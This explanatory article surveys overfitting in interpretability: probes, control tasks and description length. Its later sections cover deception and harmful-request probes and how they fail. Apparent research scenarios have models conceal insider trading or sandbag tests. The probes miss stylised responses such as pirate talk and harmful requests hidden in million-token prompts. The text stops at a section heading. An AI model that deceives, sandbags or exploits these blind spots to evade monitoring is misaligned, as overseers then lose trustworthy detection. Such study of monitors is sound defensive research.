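# Overfitting in interpretability: when explanations of a model fit only the data they came from

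## What does it mean for an explanation of a model to overfit?

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside the network. An explanation might be that one direction in a model's internal state tracks whether a sentence is in French, or that a few dozen components together pick the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers arrive at such explanations by fitting something to data, so the explanations can overfit, meaning that they match the data they came from but fail on other data. An overfitted explanation is correct for some examples but wrong about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, all of which involve more than the examples already studied.

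### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the standard design, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single token. The activation at a given layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs that earlier heads and blocks have added to it. This activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers mostly look for meaning in directions in that space because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

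A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts that the property is present if the total is above a threshold. It is trained on labelled activations, where the label might be whether a sentence is in French. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Scientists can decode the category of an object someone sees from much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

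A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has a direction and, on each token, an activation strength. Researchers or language models read the passages on which a latent is strongest and describe what those passages share. People call a latent a feature once it has a meaning attached.

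In activation patching, a researcher records an activation on one input, runs the network on another input, replaces the corresponding activation with the recorded one, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that this part of the network matters to whatever differs between the two inputs.

A circuit is a set of components in the network, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The researcher defines the behaviour by a set of prompts. A common way to find the circuit is to patch connections one at a time and discard those whose effect falls below a threshold. The researcher counts the circuit a success if it recovers the full network's performance on those prompts. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches that performance.

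### Ordinary overfitting

Machine learning researchers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. A model with many adjustable parameters can get its training examples right partly by learning quirks of those examples as well as general patterns. The standard defence is to split the data into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for choosing between models and settings, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam and the test set to the real one.

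*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that when we choose the hypothesis that fits a sample best, its error on that sample underestimates its true error rate. If the sample played no part in the choice, each example is an independent draw, and the probability that the hypothesis gets it wrong is exactly the true error rate. This guarantee applies to new data of the same kind, but not under distribution shift, where the data differ in kind, such as in topic, format or language.

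### An explanation is a fitted object

To carry these ideas over, one has to say what an explanation predicts. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose to treat every explanation as a surrogate model: a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. An interpretability task then has three ingredients. There is a distribution μ of questions about the network, which may concern its ordinary running or what would happen if someone forced an activation to a given value. There is an explanation class E, the set of explanations that the method can return. And there is a measure D of the error between the network's real answer and the surrogate's. The quality of an explanation e is its expected error,

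L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

For a linear probe, each question is which label goes with an activation, E contains all linear classifiers, and D counts misclassifications. For a circuit, each question is what the network outputs on a prompt, E contains the subgraphs, and D measures how much the output changes when the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit. For an English description of a latent, each question is how strongly the latent will fire on a given text, and E contains every description that fits in a short phrase.

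Researchers can't observe L(e) directly, so they pick an explanation e that makes the average error small on a finite extraction set, the data from which the explanation came. Error on this set may be lower than error on other questions from the same distribution, and error on that distribution may be lower than error on the questions the published claim is about. Textbooks usually call only the first gap overfitting. The second does at least as much harm in interpretability, because a claim such as "this direction represents danger" leaves out the 500 prompts it is based on.

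A good fit can mislead because the examples are too few or all of one kind, because the class of explanations is flexible enough to fit well regardless of what the model computes, or because the explanation was chosen as the best of many candidates. Testing on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind that was not used to find, fit or choose the explanation, reveals some of these problems but not others.

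### Too few examples: 200 coin tosses

Suppose we label 200 activations by tossing a coin for each one. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, the width of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. The labels are unrelated to the activations, but a linear probe can still separate heads from tails without error, as long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Giving every activation the right score for its label means solving 200 equations in 2,304 unknown weights. Because the equations are independent and there are more unknowns than equations, a solution always exists.

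Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the full count. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states, the number of labellings of m points in n dimensions that a plane through the origin can separate is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For m = 200 and n = 2,304 the bracket takes in every nonzero term and comes to 2^199. Doubled, that is 2^200, the number of all possible labellings, so none is out of the probe's reach. Even with 4,608 activations, twice the dimension, the probe would still separate half of all random labellings.

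On new activations with new coin tosses the probe's expected accuracy is 50%, whatever its weights. A test on 200 of them has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a score anywhere from 43% to 57% is unremarkable. The held-out set exposes the failure at once. What the example rules out is any appeal to training accuracy: with so few points in so many dimensions, a perfect score was available for any labels at all. (General position can fail in practice. If the same activation turns up twice with opposite labels, no probe can get both right.)

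### One kind of data: two properties that never come apart

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for dangerous requests, but in the dataset every dangerous request is a question and every harmless one is a command. Let A be +1 for dangerous and −1 for harmless, and let B be +1 for a question and −1 for a command. The activation is A·u + B·v plus noise, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of lengths 1 and 2, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Because v is longer than u, the activation varies more with the form of the request than with its danger.

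Because A and B are always equal in this dataset, the data can't be used to tell u from v. The best linear probe points along u + v. It correctly classifies 98.7% of examples, and it will do equally well on held-out examples, however many the researcher collects. But the probe mostly detects questions, so on dangerous commands and harmless questions its average score becomes A × (1 − 4) = −3A, which has the wrong sign, and its accuracy falls to 9%.

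A probe along u alone, which does track danger, would score 84% on both the original held-out set and the new cases. A researcher who picked probes by held-out accuracy would have rejected it. If u were zero, so that the network did not represent danger at all, a probe trained on the original data would still score 97.7% on that data.

More data of the same kind cannot help distinguish the supposed mechanism from competing shortcuts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing interpretations under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism and break the shortcuts. This is good advice but hard to follow completely, because researchers must first think of the shortcuts.

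Whether an explanation holds up can depend on the interventions used to test it as much as on the text. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output for both inputs, as do a circuit containing only B and one containing both, so more prompts can't distinguish them. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, which predicts 0 when the real network outputs 1. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit. Méloux and colleagues call a task non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations share the lowest error, and they argue that most common interpretability tasks are non-identifiable.

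### Explanations that do the work themselves

Suppose a network is given "37 + 58" and its activation holds both numbers, but the network never adds them. A large nonlinear probe trained on enough examples could learn addition and output 95. It would also give correct sums for new pairs, so it would pass a held-out test. But it would be wrong to infer that the network had computed the sum. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes.

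A held-out set therefore catches an overly flexible class of explanations only when the flexibility is used to memorise the data. If a probe uses it to learn the task itself, the researcher needs another comparison, such as a control task, which measures how well the probe can learn randomly assigned labels. Restricting the class also helps, although even linear explanations can be too flexible, as the 200 coin tosses show. Circuits have a similar problem because the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of connections, which increases the chance that a spurious subgraph fits.

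### The best of many candidates

Interpretability researchers make many choices, such as which layer, which token position, and which of a dictionary's many thousands of latents to study. If a researcher scores 1,000 latents as detectors of a property on the same 200 examples, and the latents are unrelated to the property and to one another, each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 61%. A single useless latent would score that high only about once in a thousand tries. The high score comes from selecting the best of many latents, since none of them was fitted to the examples.

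The same happens when the 200 examples are a validation set. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) starts from the fact that a validation error is an unbiased estimate for any one model but becomes optimistic for a model chosen because its validation error was lowest. A held-out set reveals the problem if it played no part in the choice. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the example of machine learning competitions, in which a judge keeps the test set from the contestants. Interpretability papers seldom have such a judge, and Barez and colleagues complain that many report carefully selected examples without failure cases or coverage statistics. The salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a warning about the same problem. In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon, tested many spots in its brain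 without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to human emotions.

### Whose error is it?

An explanation of a network should be judged by whether it matches what the network does, even when the network relies on a shortcut that makes it wrong about the world. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model will fail on a fish in open water. "It looks for fingers" is a good explanation because it predicts that failure, while "it looks for fins" might fit every photograph in an angling collection and still be wrong about the model.

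Probes blur this distinction because their labels usually come from facts about the world. When a probe for true statements makes errors on a new topic, its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe learned an irrelevant feature or the network has the facts wrong.

An explanation can also fail by being too simple. Suppose a network encodes a property by whether two internal signals agree. A linear probe on those two signals can get at most three of the four combinations right, no matter how much training data it has. Méloux and colleagues use the term "residual risk" for the lowest error that any member of the explanation class can reach, and recommend that researchers report it. Given enough data, this failure shows up on the extraction set itself, without a held-out set. The usual mistake is to conclude from the probe's poor score that the network lacks the property. A nonlinear probe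 would find it, but the same flexibility let the addition probe find a sum that the network had never computed.

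## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself?

Testing on held-out data could not reveal that the probe had learned to do the addition itself, so researchers also use control tasks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced these for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

### Random labels for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The method relies on the difference between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and its tokens, which are the places where that word occurs. It has four steps:

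1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, with common tags more likely to come up.
2. Give every token of that type the same tag, whatever its context. If "run" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence, both in the training data and in the held-out data.
3. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

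The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The control task's tags are random, so grammatical information doesn't help predict them. To predict them accurately, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and have memorized that word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads sentences in both directions with recurrent networks. The table gives percentages for the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, which combine a word with its surroundings.

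| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger probe is more than 20 points more accurate on the random tags, where it does almost as well as it does on the real ones.

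All of these accuracies come from held-out sentences. In the earlier example of 200 coin tosses, a held-out set exposed the memorisation because each new activation came with a new toss. Here the probe memorises a label for each word, and many of the same words recur in the held-out sentences. A probe that has learned to label "run" as an adverb in training will be right about every "run" in the held-out set. The highest accuracy it can reach is the share of held-out tokens whose word also occurred in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest. Testing on more held-out sentences from the same source would not lower the score.

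Comparing selectivity can help in choosing between probes. If two probes tag equally well and one is much worse at memorising, the weaker memoriser's score is better evidence that the tags are easy to read from the activations. But a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from the network. Control accuracy shows how well a probe could do by memorising, and the probe may have done something else on the real task.

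The errors of the two probes support the same conclusion. Hewitt and Liang found that the larger probe was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, but more often mislabelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. They suspect that the larger probe picked up separate signals for plurals and proper names and combined them itself.

### What makes a probe more selective

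Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but lowered control accuracy by 12 points. Training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of the full 39,832 also improved selectivity in tagging, presumably because a few examples are enough to show a general rule, while random tags have to be learned word by word. A well-chosen weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved it too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity in tagging for the MLP probes (those with hidden layers). With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Researchers usually adjust such settings until training and held-out accuracy agree, but memorising words raises both.

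The results are less clear-cut on a harder task, dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find the word that each word attaches to in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the control task, each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. With default settings, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights, gets 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer gets 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned arbitrary rules slightly better than English syntax. A probe with two hidden layers gets 93.9% and 92.0%, a selectivity of 1.9. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity to 16.7.

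On this task, strong weight decay raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real labels to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may not be able to extract some syntactic information, in which case a less selective probe may be the right choice.

Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. The linear probe is slightly more accurate at tagging from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may therefore look better at grammar only because it is closer to the input, where individual words are easier to identify. This reversal doesn't occur with the bilinear probe for dependency edges, which scores higher on the first layer by both measures, though the difference in selectivity is small (6.7 against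 6.2).

### The argument for using the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole idea of holding a probe back. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that an activation R gives about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits equals H(T | R) plus a nonnegative term for how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate of the mutual information,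 and there is no difference between a representation that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned to tag.

They also object to control tasks. A word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity also leads researchers to choose probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a good deal of vocabulary.

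A control function is an alternative to random labels that keeps the labels and degrades the input. It replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word type, and the gain is the number of extra bits of information about the labels that the original activation provides. This method was tested on a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, in 11 languages. In English, the grammatical tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on ordinary word vectors leaves 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT leaves 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of the 11 languages. In several others the estimated gain was negative. The true gain can't be negative, so those estimates must come from imperfect probes. Much of what looks like knowledge of grammar in a tagging probe is available from the word type alone.

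Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out that the main argument proves too much. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us only about English, not BERT. The same problem arises with the network that holds 37 and 58 without adding them. Its activation determines the sum, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it could be. Most researchers want to know whether the network has put the information in a form that is easy to use. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and suggest that future work should define it properly.

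Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend the distinction. A probe's loss can be low because the activations carry a lot of information or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Their further argument that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent criteria for choosing probes is less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations are very weak, though about as high as the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion. Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but these labels are random tags that depend on the word, so any probe that can identify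 the word can learn its tag.

Simplicity should not be the only goal either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that, judged only by what simple probes can extract, random vectors or vectors that just number the words almost always encode more linguistic structure than BERT. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the whole curves, which seems more defensible than using only the best probe.

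### The control task is not a test of the probe alone

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this does not hold. Their probe is a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence, and the frozen language model GPT-2 outputs the tag itself, without a separate classifier. This probe reached 94.28% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it reached 13.14%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so the prefix seems to learn very little by itself.

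Yet on the control task with the trained GPT-2, the prompting probe scored 74.48%, against 69.58% for an MLP probe and 48.75% for a linear one. It would be the worst of the three by selectivity. When Li and colleagues repeated the control task on the random-weight copy, the prompting probe fell to 7.66%, the MLP probe to 45.71% and the linear probe to 35.76%. So the trained network contributed a lot to accuracy on the "random" task, at the least by making words easy to recognise.

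Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already assumed something like this, since it explains a difference in control accuracy by how easily a probe can identify the words from each layer. But the result does show that control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation, so it can't be used as a measure of the probe's capacity alone. It is safest for comparing probes that read the same fixed activations. A trained prefix doesn't meet that condition because it changes the activations as the network computes them.

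### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe, Alice would need −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p, so labels the probe predicted confidently and correctly would take almost no bits. But Bob has no probe yet, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

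With an online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first block of labels with no compression. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and she uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, … , t_S, the total length is

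L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A property that a probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. The probe soon gives high probability to the right label if the property has a clear direction in the activations, but for an arbitrary property it improves only as it memorises more cases. For simplicity, assume the probability of the right label is constant within each block.

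| Labels sent | Clear property: probability, cost | Arbitrary property: probability, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50, 100 bits | 0.50, 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 0.90, 15 bits | 0.60, 74 bits |
| 201–400 | 0.95, 15 bits | 0.75, 83 bits |
| 401–800 | 0.98, 12 bits | 0.90, 61 bits |
| Total | 142 bits | 318 bits |

Without any learning, each set would take 800 bits to encode. Even if the two probes reach the same accuracy after training on all 800 labels, one code is more than twice as long as the other.

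Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and reporting accuracy on a held-out test set. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, which again looks close, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. They also tried a variational code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and prunes units that add more to that length than they save. It left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The pruning chooses the probe's size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a good one.

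In the layer below, where each word has one fixed vector regardless of context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Accuracy was higher on random tags because a word always determines its random tag but only usually determines its real one. The code was longer because the probe has to learn the random tags one word at a time. In this layer, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

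Selectivity and description length can rank a network's layers differently, though. Real tags take 96 kilobits to encode from the first contextual layer and 115 from the second, so description length ranks the first layer higher, as accuracy does, while selectivity ranks the second higher. Random tags also have a longer code on the second layer, 717 kilobits against 515, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words are harder to identify there. The rankings differ because selectivity counts easy access to the word against a layer. That makes sense for a researcher who suspects that the probe is reading words and looking up their tags, but not for one who wants to know where tags are easiest to read.

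Measuring description length also requires choices. The variational code depends on a prior over the probe's weights, and *Pareto Probing* warns that a suitable prior can favour almost any probe. The online code avoids an explicit penalty for model size but depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that the result is specific to one dataset size. They propose fixing a target loss and measuring how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it.

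Neither method rules out shortcuts. In the earlier dataset where every dangerous request was a question, a linear probe could learn to detect questions from a few examples, so the code would be short. Its selectivity could also be high, because random labels test how well a probe can memorise, and a probe can learn a shortcut without memorising.

### Controls in recent work

Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check on probes, and describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. They don't mention that the test works only if each random label belongs to something that recurs in the held-out data. Otherwise, the control accuracy will be at chance however much the probe memorises.

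*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) draws a new random label for every token, and acknowledges that the control therefore stays at chance by construction. In one comparison, accuracy rose by 26.71 points between two places in the network and selectivity by 26.70, so subtracting the control accuracy added no information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, gives each test question its own random answer letter and reports selectivity above 25% for all five versions of its model. If no question appears in both training and test data, that figure is accuracy minus chance, and it would be no lower for a probe with a huge capacity to memorise.

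*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to track when 12 properties of words become readable during the training of two Pythia language models. For grammatical tags, the training and test sentences share words, so a control probe can score well by memorising them. For word-frequency statistics, no word sequence appears in both sets, so the control adds little because memorising sequences can't raise the test score.

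Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapt the idea to test whether a probe memorises positions rather than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, they study activations from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They patch each activation into a run where the model must answer at once, and label it by whether that run gets the answer right. A linear probe predicts this label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.) But the label depends partly on how far into the reasoning the activation comes, and the same positions recur in new questions, so a probe could beat guessing by memorising positions. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position a fixed random label, and the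 control probe reached 0.615. They also shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and got 0.552. The probe does use position, but position can account for only a small part of its score. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the three figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532.

A control can also show that a high score is uninformative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a nonlinear probe's result only if it meets a minimum selectivity. When probes had to name an object's colour, the right answer was among their top ten guesses 82% to 99% of the time across six language models, but control probes did just as well. Guessing the most common colours was apparently enough to score this high. Probes for an object's category met the minimum on all six models.

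*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines both methods for a time-series model. A probe passes only if it compresses the real labels and does not compress the control labels at all. This test is strict enough that the ELMo probe would have failed it, since it compressed its random tags about tenfold.

Control tasks that assign random labels to words are also hard to extend beyond single words. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for part-of-speech tags in six languages, and found positive selectivity at every layer of seven models for all the languages except Igbo. They could not build one for news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text. The method was also awkward for names of people and places, which often span several words. For both topics and names, they instead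 compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones. Word-level controls don't fit most probes for truth and deception either, because these usually classify whole statements.

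## Do truth and deception probes work outside their training data?

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on simple factual statements to classify them as true or false from a language model's activations. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes misclassified negated versions of statements from the training data, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Negating a statement reverses its truth, so a probe that detected truth should have reversed its classification. These probes had apparently learned something else that correlated with truth in the original statements.

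Researchers have since turned to deception, where a model asserts something it believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for deception detectors. The weaker is that they become one of several tools for auditing models, for which a moderate correlation with lying would be enough. The stronger is that they support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a less than 5% chance that it thinks it has a particular hidden goal. Both depend on how well a detector works under distribution shift, because researchers have to train on the lies they can produce, and nobody has examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its goals.

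### How to build a deception probe

The best-known method for training a deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, published in 2025. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the researcher gives the model a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", twice, each time as if the model had written it. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other follows an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher drops the last five tokens, so the text ends before it is clear whether the statement is true, and records the activations for the remaining tokens at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on these activations to predict which instruction the model received.

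The response is identical under both instructions, so the probe has to rely on traces that the instruction leaves in the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret these traces as an intention to deceive, but the probe would work equally well if they only reflected that the model had been told to deceive.

To use the probe on a new response, the researcher averages the probe's score over the response's tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, exceed it.

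Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on statements about whales and tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in much more realistic scenarios, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe transferred impressively, with an AUROC above 0.96 on such datasets. They also reported detecting at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

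Probes transfer much worse between scenarios in smaller models. For five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the same dataset. Their mean on the other two datasets was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. However, the 70B model had written the responses, so the small models' activations may not reflect deception by the small models themselves. The datasets also differ in format, with free dialogue for role-playing and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging.

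The result for Llama 3.1 8B also depends on details of the set-up. Its role-playing probe scored 0.157 on sandbagging when it read a layer about a quarter of the way through the network. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports 0.606 for the same transfer from a layer near the middle. Neither score is high enough to be useful, but only the first suggests that the two kinds of deception point in opposite directions.

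### Wording and style

The hypothetical probe for dangerous requests described earlier mostly detected questions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in real datasets. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models, using harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. The classifiers were almost always more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections.

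They then tested the probes on harmful requests from other collections. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one new collection and 0.4% on another, so the probe classified almost every harmful request as harmless. Because both collections contain only harmful requests, these figures depend heavily on the threshold. The probe might still have given harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones, even though nearly all the harmful ones fell below the threshold.

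A second experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical form of a harmful request, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

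A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on held-out requests from the original collections. The collections differ so much in wording that a high score on them is no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording, though this doesn't prove that the probes were counting words too.

A change in response style can make deception probes fail in a similar way. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and all of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data. When the models responded in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

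The recovery on unseen styles is good evidence that the original training data was too narrow. But all the main datasets used system prompts to make the model honest or deceptive, and the extra training data varied only the style. A probe that detects an instruction to deceive, whatever the style, would pass this test even if it couldn't detect lies the model told without being instructed to.

Adding data can make a training set narrower. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) started with one to ten real spam emails and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of examples improved their probes, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made them worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the language model's writing style.

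### Long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made test prompts of up to about a million tokens by combining short requests with whole code repositories. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
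|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, highest single tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

The linear probe fails because it averages its score over the whole prompt. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 points higher than the surrounding code, they raise the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. The probe's direction may be good, but averaging dilutes its signal. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, fails for a similar reason when trained only on short prompts.

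Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Scoring each prompt by its highest average over any ten consecutive tokens worked almost as well without any long training prompts. Using the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because some of a million tokens are likely to score high by chance. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

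### Different kinds of lie

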